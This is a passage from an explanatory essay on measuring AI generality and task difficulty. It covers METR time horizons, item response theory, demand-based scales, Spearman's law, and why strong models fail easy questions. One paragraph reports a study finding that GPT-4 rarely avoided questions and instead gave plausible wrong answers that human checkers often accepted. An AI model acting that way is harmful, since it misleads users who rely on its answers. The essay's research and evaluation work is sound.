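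A scale can favour one method of solving the task, which may explain part of the difference. A program that classifies each flower by a vote among its ten nearest neighbours will get nearly every flower with a disagreement below 0.5 right and nearly every flower above 0.5 wrong. On the neighbour scale it is therefore almost perfectly general by construction, with a capability of about 0.5. To reach a higher capability, a program has to classify some flowers correctly against the majority of their neighbours, and its spread goes up unless those successes follow the order of difficulty. This fits the real results, in which the most general program had a capability of 0.525 and a spread of 0.113, and the most capable had a capability of 0.797 and a spread of 0.194.

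Both measures are based on the flowers, not on the programs' results. So researchers who agree that difficulty should be intrinsic to the task can still disagree about how general a program is.

### Estimates from a population of test-takers

Item response theory avoids having to decide in advance what makes an item hard. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

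θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. With a = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose ability is a point lower has a 27% chance. If a is the same for every item, this is the Rasch model.

The estimates of ability and difficulty depend on each other, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. Statistical software can still estimate both by assuming a shape for the curve and for the distribution of abilities. As a rule of thumb, the method needs at least 20 items and well over 200 test-takers. It also can't estimate a new item's difficulty until someone has tried it.

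A task's measured difficulty can change when the population of systems changes. Suppose that nine of ten systems can add but not multiply, and the tenth can multiply but not add. Only 10% fail the additions and 90% fail the multiplications, so addition looks easy. If we then add 20 copies of the tenth system, the failure rates become 70% for addition and 30% for multiplication, and the original nine appear to be failing the easy items. This is a bigger problem when testing AI systems than when testing schoolchildren, because AI systems are easy to copy and release in slightly different versions.

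Extrinsic scales also tend to make systems look general, as with the programs that played video games. In the study by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, mean normalised generality averaged 0.75 over seven analyses with extrinsic difficulty and 0.52 over six with intrinsic difficulty. The tasks and participants also differed between the two sets of analyses, so the type of scale may account for only part of that gap.

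Testers can reduce both problems by estimating difficulties from one population, holding them constant, and then testing a system from outside that population. The Othello opponents were graded this way, by their results against random players.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, ties difficulty to the models available when it was made. Its organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and kept only those that the models got wrong. Phan and colleagues report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%. Some of that may be luck, because a question that a model answers correctly half the time can pass the filter when the model happens to get it wrong, then give the model points later.

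In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The questions had not changed in those two years, but most were no longer hard for the best models. The filter also puts all the questions at nearly the same level, too hard for the models of the day, so the exam measures performance at roughly one level of difficulty. Without another measure of difficulty, we can't tell whether the questions Claude Fable 5.2 missed were the hardest or some of the easiest.

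### The time people need

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. Its time horizons have become one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

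Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically about four engineers attempt each one. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits the curve

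ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. This is an agent characteristic curve with human time as the difficulty scale. α moves the curve sideways and β is its slope, so each doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side by β.

The slope β determines how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons are. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0 at 50% and 1.386 at 80%, so a task must get longer by 1.386/β doublings for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 50%. If the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, the gap is log₂ 6 = 2.585 doublings, and β is 1.386/2.585, or about 0.54. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which gives a ratio of about 5.5 and a slope of about 0.56.

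If the scale starts at tasks short enough for almost certain success, capability is the position of the 50% horizon, and the slope β gives a spread of about 1.81/β doublings.

| 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Slope β | Spread, in doublings | Success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.54 | 3.4 | 86% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.3 | 99% |

A model like the one in the middle row, with a 50% horizon of two hours, would still fail one in seven tasks that take a person 12 minutes. Headlines about time horizons usually give only the 50% figure, which leaves out generality.

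The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

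METR followed this in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. If such work takes people no longer than the coding tasks that the same models solve, then the time people need doesn't capture something that makes the work hard for models.

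### Where human time goes wrong

METR warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people who attempt the tasks lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. METR also warns that the tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The most important warning for generality is that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on the kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that a model solves every coding task up to two hours and none beyond, and every visual task up to one minute and none beyond. It is perfectly general within each kind, with a spread of zero. If a tester pools equal numbers of both kinds at every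 length, the model succeeds on everything up to a minute, on half the tasks from one minute to two hours, and on nothing longer. Its spread rises to about 3.5 doublings. If the visual tasks were instead graded by how hard they are for this model, the spread would be zero again.

Even within software, the scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI models, and compared these estimates with how long the tasks take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

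The choice of difficulty scale also affects measured generality. Suppose a model solves every task that takes humans under 2 minutes, half of those that take 2 to 30 minutes, and none that take longer. Its spread in human time is about 2 doublings. If a scale of difficulty for AI compresses the 2-to-30-minute range to a tenth of its length, the model's spread also falls to a tenth.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their correction on families of related tasks they had left out when fitting the curves. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though some differences were small. The abilities they estimated from the models' results were almost the same as METR's horizons after a change of units. So METR's chart may be a good record of how able the models are, even where its figures in hours and minutes are misleading.

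AI success is strongly related to the time humans take across METR's software tasks as a whole, but not on every kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian mention an earlier METR analysis that found little correlation between the two in understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

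A single number may not be enough to describe difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each item on 18 demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five concern knowledge, for example of natural or social sciences. The last two are how unusual the item is and how much work it contains. Only the workload scale is based on human time, using the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. They also record how hard the item is to guess correctly.

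Written rubrics describe each level, with three examples. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A system then gets one characteristic curve per demand. Zhou and colleagues draw the curve for knowledge of natural science, for instance, using only items on which no other demand is rated higher. The system's ability is roughly the level of that demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

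The 18 abilities make up an ability profile, which can help explain failures. For example, if the profile had only four abilities, a system at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires level 4 in the second ability and the system is only at level 2. In the experiments, larger models mostly had higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

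As their main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 language models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The average was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, the same as for a language model specially trained on the text of the questions. It was 0.81 on new tasks, against 0.79 for the trained language model, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore carry over to unfamiliar material fairly well, and much better than predictions from an average score, which give every item the same probability and so get 0.5. But the drop to 0.75 is substantial, and it was largest for the reasoning models, which are the most like today's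 models.

The ratings might partly reflect what GPT-4o finds hard, because GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and its results were the easiest to predict, at 0.88. However, the largest Llama model was almost as predictable, at 0.87. The fitted curves also depend on an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which gets half the total weight. This point keeps the ability estimates stable, but it makes the slopes of the curves a poor basis for measuring spread.

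*Nature* later published the work, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a page on the method.

The main consequence for generality is that reliability has to be assessed separately for each of the 18 demands. A system can be reliable up to a high level of logical reasoning but unreliable at every level of spatial reasoning. Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much weight to give each demand, as with any measure of breadth.

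### Each agent's own chance of success

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, assess each pairing of agent and task separately instead of grading tasks on a common scale. They use the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, which testers can estimate by running the agent on the task many times. They regard this as difficulty relative to the agent and to whoever grades the answer, just as an assignment can be hard for one pupil and easy for another.

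They then look at how these probabilities are distributed over the tasks. In their example, an agent meets one task 75% of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2. It meets another task 25% of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.8. Its average probability of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Changing either the agent or the mix of tasks can change the distribution.

A guesser with a 50% chance on every task has the same characteristic curve as a specialist that always solves the same half of the tasks, but the distribution can distinguish them. The last row of the table is based on METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which the table treats as having a 50% chance of success.

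| Agent | Success in one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours | 50% | 66% | 34% |

GPT-5 is closer to the specialist. For most of these tasks, some feature of the task that human time doesn't measure decides the outcome. The same is true of METR's data as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if human time were all that mattered, repeated runs of one model on one task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%.

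An agent's own success rates can't serve as the difficulty scale for a generality score. If a task's difficulty for an agent is 1 minus its chance of success, every agent succeeds 90% of the time at difficulty 0.1 and 10% of the time at 0.9. Any agent with tasks at every level then has the same curve, with a capability of 0.5 and a spread of about 0.29, whether it is a chess program or a person. Milletarì and Kundu aim to separate an agent's inconsistency on single tasks from real differences between tasks, and they don't propose using the probabilities as a difficulty scale.

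### Predicting the results of new systems

The best test of a difficulty scale is whether it predicts the successes of systems that played no part in building it. Suppose testers grade a thousand tasks by difficulty and fix the grades. They then try a new system on a hundred of the tasks to find how its success rate changes with difficulty, and use this to predict its results on the other nine hundred. If the predictions are good for people, language models and other programs alike, we can treat difficulty as a property of the task for most purposes. If each kind of system needs its own scale, anyone who reports a generality score has to specify which scale they used.

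GPT-5's curve gives it a 50% chance of success on every task of about two hours. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, that prediction has an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who knew GPT-5's true chance on each task would have an average squared error of only about 0.08, if that chance is 50% on the tasks with mixed results. A better scale of difficulty could remove up to two thirds of the error.

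Human time passes part of this test. METR measured it on people, and it still predicts each new model's results on software tasks, though not on videos. Nguyen and Fithian's correction hasn't been tested this way, because they held back tasks but used all 26 models to estimate it. They could fit it to the older models and see how well it predicts the newer ones. The 18 rubrics have the advantage that they didn't come from the 15 models' results, but each prediction program was trained on results from the model it was predicting. Humanity's Last Exam did badly, since questions that every leading model had failed in early 2025 gave little indication of what would be hard for a model in late 2026.

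On this evidence, difficulty depends on both the task and the solver, but similar solvers agree enough on which tasks are hard for a common scale to be useful. A generality score for language models on software tasks can reasonably use the time humans take as its measure of difficulty, if the testers allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody has yet shown that a single scale works equally well for language models, people and rats.

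## Do more capable systems stop failing on easy tasks?

Most people expect anyone who can solve hard problems to solve easy ones too. By the same reasoning, a program should fail on fewer easy tasks as it gets better at hard ones. But if generality behaved like the g factor in psychology, the most capable systems would be the least general. Charles Spearman, who discovered the g factor, also found that it was weaker among able people than among less able ones, which psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

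### Spearman's law and its critics

Spearman divided people who had taken a set of mental tests into a normal-ability group and a low-ability group. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal-ability group. Spearman compared general ability to energy, and thought that people who already had a lot of it gained less from having more. A later explanation is that a weakness in some central mental process holds all of a person's skills down to the same level, while people without such a weakness can be good at one thing and poor at another.

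The psychologist Arthur Jensen objected that able groups usually vary less in ability, which lowers the correlations by itself. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a person's general ability and a separate skill that only that test requires. The correlation between two tests is then

G / (G + T),

where G is the variance of general ability within the group and T is the variance of each separate skill. If T is 1, a G of 3.55 gives a correlation of 0.78 and a G of 0.89 gives 0.47. The second G is a quarter of the first, which means that the standard deviation is half as large. So if general ability varied half as widely in the normal group as in the low-ability group, that alone could produce Spearman's result, even though general ability contributes to everyone's score in the same way.

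The effect also depends on the choice of tests. In 1995, Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to an able group and easier ones to a less able group. The effect disappeared, and the able group had the higher correlations. Psychologists still disagree about whether the law holds for people.

### The law restated for AI

Hernández-Orallo applied the law to AI by treating programs as the people and tasks as the tests. He ranked the programs by average result, formed overlapping groups from the weakest to the strongest, and calculated the average correlation between tasks within each group. If the law held, the correlation would fall as the groups got stronger.

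He first used the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 unfamiliar games with five levels each. Treating each level as a task gave 245 tasks, whose average correlation was only 0.106 and was about the same in strong groups as in weak ones. He then matched the tasks to each group's ability, as Fogarty and Stankov had done. He based difficulty on the programs' average results, because the games' own level numbers had almost no relation to how well the programs did. The correlations now rose slightly with ability, but the rise was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes he tried.

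The other experiment used 256 tiny artificial worlds, each a row of 21 cells containing 0 or 1, with its own rule for how the cells change. A program moves along the row, changes cells, and earns rewards when there are 1s nearby. With 400 randomly generated programs, the average correlation was 0.125, probably because a program that keeps writing 1s does well in many of the worlds. When Hernández-Orallo reversed the goal in half of the worlds and let the programs see their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004. When he matched the tasks to ability, the correlation again rose very slightly in the stronger groups.

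Neither experiment supports Spearman's law. Hernández-Orallo suggested that the opposite might hold for AI, with stronger correlations among more able systems, but he considered his evidence too weak to establish it. The programs were also a poor test of the law because they had hardly any general factor to diminish.

Language models are a better test in this respect. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a clear general factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked such a factor over time on four benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones.

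This looks like Spearman's law, but four models are far too few to establish it. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the largest factor among four models would account for roughly 60% of the variance by chance. The leading models were also close to full marks on some benchmarks, which reduces the differences between them, so Jensen's objection applies here too. When Krakauer added the models to the pool one by one, the general factor always accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

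Even a clear trend in the general factor wouldn't show whether strong models fail on easy tasks. If every model in a group failed the same easy task, their results on it wouldn't vary, so the task would have no effect on the factor.

### Capability and generality in people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by measuring each individual's capability and normalised generality separately. If Spearman's law held for these measures, the two would be negatively correlated.

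In one experiment, 496 people tried 23 mazes, looking for the route that collected the most dots. Their mean normalised generality was 0.31, but 66 of them (13.31%) scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. They may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, though with 23 mazes some of these scores could be due to chance. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so the best solvers were about as general as the rest.

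Among the 48 people who continued series of letters, the correlation was 0.36. The more capable people therefore tended to be more general.

The highest correlation, 0.92, came from a test of object recognition in which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared people, macaques and six kinds of artificial neural network. The participants saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. But the researchers warn that the design may have caused the high correlation. The range of difficulties was narrow, so a group that did very well would fail only at the hard end and automatically look general. The researchers also had only pooled results, which counted 1,472 people as one participant and five macaques as another.

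The rats that had to remember smells had nearly flat curves and were among the least general participants. People weren't always the most general, since machines were more general than people on a benchmark of simple artificial environments with rewards.

The only clear sign of diminishing returns came from the programs that classified irises, and only on one of two difficulty scales. These experiments are therefore evidence against a universal law that generality falls as capability rises. They don't show that capable individuals stop failing on easy tasks, because a correlation near zero means only that the pattern of failures doesn't depend on capability.

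### Larger language models and easy questions

Several of the same researchers later asked whether language models were becoming more reliable on questions people find easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which was built by a large group of scientists. Some were raw models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers.

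The models had to add numbers, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions and rearrange information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Zhou and colleagues graded each question by how many people they expected to fail it, based on features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in a scrambled word. They also asked the questions in 15 ways.

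All the models did worse as the questions got harder for people, but no family had a range of easy questions that it answered reliably across the tests. GPT models still failed to unscramble some very short words. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty, after allowing for guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

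A model can improve at every level of difficulty and still become less general. The table shows two invented models on a scale with three levels, each one unit wide.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Capability C | Spread S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 40% | 0% | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Newer model | 85% | 75% | 40% | 2.0 | 1.05 |

The newer model is better for users who just want more right answers. But someone who sees it solve hard problems will be more surprised when it fails an easy one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then gets it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

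They also recorded when a model avoided a question, either by declining or by producing text that wasn't an answer. The early models did this often, but GPT-4 hardly ever did, and it gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions they had avoided. Avoidance also rarely increased much with difficulty, even though models were more likely to be wrong on harder questions. People who checked the answers were dependable only on easy additions and a wider range of scrambled-word problems. Elsewhere they often accepted wrong answers, so the drop in avoidance can harm users. But the raw models' avoidance was often irrelevant text, so the drop doesn't mean that models lost a cautious habit.

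Zhou and colleagues suspect that the training data contained a growing share of difficult material, and that developers penalised hesitant answers. They did not test models that reason at length or use tools. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. These examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

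Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, made the comparison stricter by building pairs of questions in which the easy one is part of the hard one. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. A model's consistency is its chance of getting the easy question right given that it gets the hard one right:

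consistency = Σ P(easy) · P(hard) / Σ P(hard).

The sums run over all pairs, and each P is the model's chance of answering that question correctly. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency averaged 92.2% across mathematics, programming and following instructions, while that of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 65.5%. More capable models were usually more consistent, though there were exceptions.

The two studies are compatible. In Yang and colleagues' study, the stronger models were less likely to fail an easy question after solving its harder partner, but they still failed about one time in twelve.

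### Easy questions in 2026

Researchers now often call this pattern jaggedness. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the term as a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do. Models that produce new mathematics and expert-level code still get some very simple questions wrong.

The best current evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right in a single attempt, and succeeded at least once in every family. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's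 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, but they are still useful for comparing models. Among 12 representative models, consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, even though nearly all of them could solve at least one version in every family. The strongest models therefore fail far less often on easy questions than the weaker ones, the opposite of what diminishing returns would predict.

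*FailureScope* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in word problems about people's ages. Small open models failed all of them, while the leading commercial models in the study failed at most 20%. Both studies compare strong models with weak ones from around the same time, so they are only indirect evidence about progress over time.

Vision is the main exception. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 visual items, such as counting connected regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models have come out since, but these results show that a model can do very well on reasoning and programming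 and still score far below people on visual tasks.

### Why strong models fail on easy questions

One possible reason is that the questions are easy only for people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces surprising failures to particular abilities that people have and models lack, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. The visual tests fit this explanation well, since a model that gets 10.6% right fails too often for its errors to be occasional slips.

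*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for word puzzles. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them over 92% of the time, even though the words were in their vocabulary. The paper concludes that people and models share some of the difficulty, and that some is specific to the models.

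Another explanation is uneven training, which can leave a model with gaps in a simple skill even when it does well at a harder task that uses that skill. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, produced this effect in small neural networks. Each network saw a series of boards with numbers in five slots and had to predict the type of the next board. Only the first slot was relevant. The network had to add up the numbers in that slot, check whether the total was low, medium or high, and remember whether the latest total that wasn't medium was low or high.

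The trained networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed series, their predictions were about as wrong as if they had remembered the opposite of what they had seen. Tsiokos then found that a simple program could read the first slot's total from the networks' internal activity with 97% to 98% accuracy, but the other slots' totals with only 5% to 10% accuracy. The networks had learned only the addition they needed for the harder task. They still misjudged some of the totals they needed, mostly those close to the boundaries between low, medium and high.

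This shows that a system can succeed on a harder task without mastering a simpler one within it. Uneven learning didn't explain all the mistakes, since networks that received the exact totals still made some. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the result holds for larger systems.

Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 2,500 school mathematics problems and varied the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. This counts somewhat against Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that difficult training material causes failures on easy questions, though the hard problems here were still school mathematics. The experiment also shows that the choice of training data affects whether a model fails on easy questions.

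The simplest explanation is noise. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in phrasing or formatting can have the same effect. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each easy question correctly, its chance of getting four in a row right is 88.5%, which is close to the average rate of consistent success on Humanity's First Exam.

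People also make mistakes. Someone with the 96.1% accuracy that people averaged on the visual test would get four such questions in a row right only about 85% of the time. Comparing a model's consistency with that of a person who never makes mistakes is therefore misleading.

But permanent gaps could produce the same figures as noise. A model that always fails one version of the question in 12% of the families, and gets everything else right, would answer 97% of individual questions correctly and complete 88% of the families. Noise is clearly not the whole explanation on METR's software tasks, since repeated runs of a model on the same task usually had the same result.

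### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the three explanations by combining existing methods in one experiment. They would write pairs of questions like those of Yang and colleagues, in which the easy question is a step in the hard one, so that the order of difficulty doesn't depend on what people find hard. They would then ask several models, trained on different data, each question 20 times, starting afresh each time. This would estimate each model's chance of success on each question, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures separately from difficulty for people. Finally, they would give one model extra practice on the kinds of easy question it had failed and test it on new questions of those kinds.

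| | Repeated attempts at a failed easy question | The harder question that contains it | Effect of extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | mostly succeed | usually succeeds | little change |
| Human scale doesn't fit | mostly fail, in most models | fails as well | depends on what the model lacks |
| Uneven training | mostly fail, but on different questions in different models | may still succeed | large improvement |

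Twenty attempts at the same question are enough to tell random slips from a persistent failure. If a model had a 3% chance of slipping on each attempt, the probability of it failing at least half of them would be less than one in a billion.

Yang and colleagues found pairs of questions in which GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard question than the easier one contained in it. A badly chosen human scale of difficulty can't explain this. Different models also failed on entirely different questions, as we would expect if the cause were uneven training. However, some of the easy questions included unnecessary information that distracted the model, so they weren't strictly easier. To save money, the researchers also stopped questioning commercial models after a few attempts if at least one answer was right, which makes the estimates for single questions rough.

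The practice step would be most informative for visual questions, where current models make most of their mistakes on easy tasks. If practising on a few thousand pictures also removed the failures on new kinds of picture, the models would have lacked only suitable training. If the models improved only on pictures like those in the practice set, they would still lack something that makes these questions easy for people.

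## Can a system generalise without being general, or be general without generalising?

A model that is trained on some pictures and then improves only on new pictures of the same kind has generalised, but it has hardly become more general. Small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits are an extreme case. They classify more than 99% of new digits correctly, almost the same share as in their training data, but they can't do anything else and label even a picture of a cat as a digit.

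A system can also be general without generalising. Suppose a program stores the answer to every task up to some level of difficulty and solves each task by looking up its answer. It succeeds on everything up to that level and nothing beyond, so its spread is zero and its generality is perfect. But it hasn't generalised, because it can't handle a task that isn't in its table. Chess players use tables of this kind, called endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. If difficulty is the number of pieces, a tablebase's curve is a perfect step.

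Some systems are neither general nor able to generalise. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, trained programs on two levels of Missile Command, a game in which the player protects cities from missiles. The programs won at least 98% of their games on those levels. On two of the three new levels, they won at most 2%. They won every game on the third, but nobody can lose that level because it has more cities than missiles. The missiles always take the same paths, so the programs could win the training levels by memorising a series of moves.

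| | Succeeds on new cases | Fails on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-6.2 Astra, on elementary questions and unfamiliar games | chess endgame tablebase |
| Not general | digit classifier | Missile Command player trained on two levels |

GPT-6.2 Astra fits its cell only to a degree, since it still gets some elementary questions wrong. The placement of the other systems depends on the choice of tasks. The tablebase is general across chess positions but very narrow across games, and the digit classifier might look general to someone who tested it only on digits.

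The answers also depend on what counts as the system. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives Google DeepMind's MuZero as an example of breadth without generalisation, because it can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. That is true of the trained networks, but DeepMind trained a separate one for each game, so each network is a specialist. The training method is widely applicable and could produce a network for the 58th game too.

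### Does it matter where the breadth came from?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that work on generalisation "can ignore generality already existing in the train distribution". Suppose a company trains an assistant on examples of every kind of office work. The assistant's accuracy on held-out examples doesn't show how many kinds of work the training examples covered, or whether its mistakes are on easy jobs. On the difficulty-based account, the assistant gets full credit for whatever it can do, including everything its developers trained it for. A footnote in *On the Measure of a Model* draws a similar distinction between generality, defined as observed performance, and generalisation in learning theory.

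Chollet instead emphasises how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he gives the assistant no credit for jobs that its developers foresaw, and gives the tablebase no credit at all. Which emphasis is more useful depends on the work. An employer mostly needs to know what the assistant can already do if next year's jobs will be like this year's, but how well it learns matters more if the jobs keep changing.

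The two approaches can be combined. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest applying their curve to learning tasks, whose difficulty would depend on how much training and help the learner gets. For example, a tester could give a learner 100 unfamiliar card games and ten practice rounds of each. A spread of zero would mean that it learns every game up to some difficulty. They left this for future research, and their experiments covered only skills participants already had.

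### Tasks as samples

Generalisation usually concerns new examples of a known task. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, extends it to new tasks by treating tasks as samples from a source he calls an environment. In an environment of written characters, one task is to tell A from all other characters, and another is to tell B from all others.

The learner receives n tasks with m examples of each. It looks for a family of models that contains a good model for every one of these tasks. For characters, a good family might ignore small shifts and rotations, since these don't turn one letter into another. When a new task arrives, the learner only has to choose a model from that family, which takes fewer examples than starting from nothing. Baxter measures the quality of a family by

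average over all tasks in the source of [the lowest error that any model in the family achieves on the task].

If this number is low, the family suits most tasks that the source can produce, including those the learner hasn't met. A learner that does well on new tasks from a wide source therefore has both breadth and generalisation. If the source is narrow, the learner may generalise well but have little breadth. Baxter describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then successfully used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The program generalised well to new tasks, but all of them involved reading Japanese characters.

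Such a learner can go wrong in two ways. If it has seen too few tasks, it may choose a family that suits only those tasks. If it has seen too few examples of each task, it may misjudge what the tasks require. Learning more tasks can help with the second problem as well, because the tasks share information. For neural networks that learn a common set of features, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task grows like

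a + b/n.

Here a is the number of examples per task that a learner needs if it already has the right features, and b measures how complicated the possible sets of features are. If a is 50 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a learner with a single task needs 10,050 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 150 examples of each, and with 10,000 tasks it needs only 51. But the number of tasks it needs before it can rely on the features for new tasks also grows in proportion to b.

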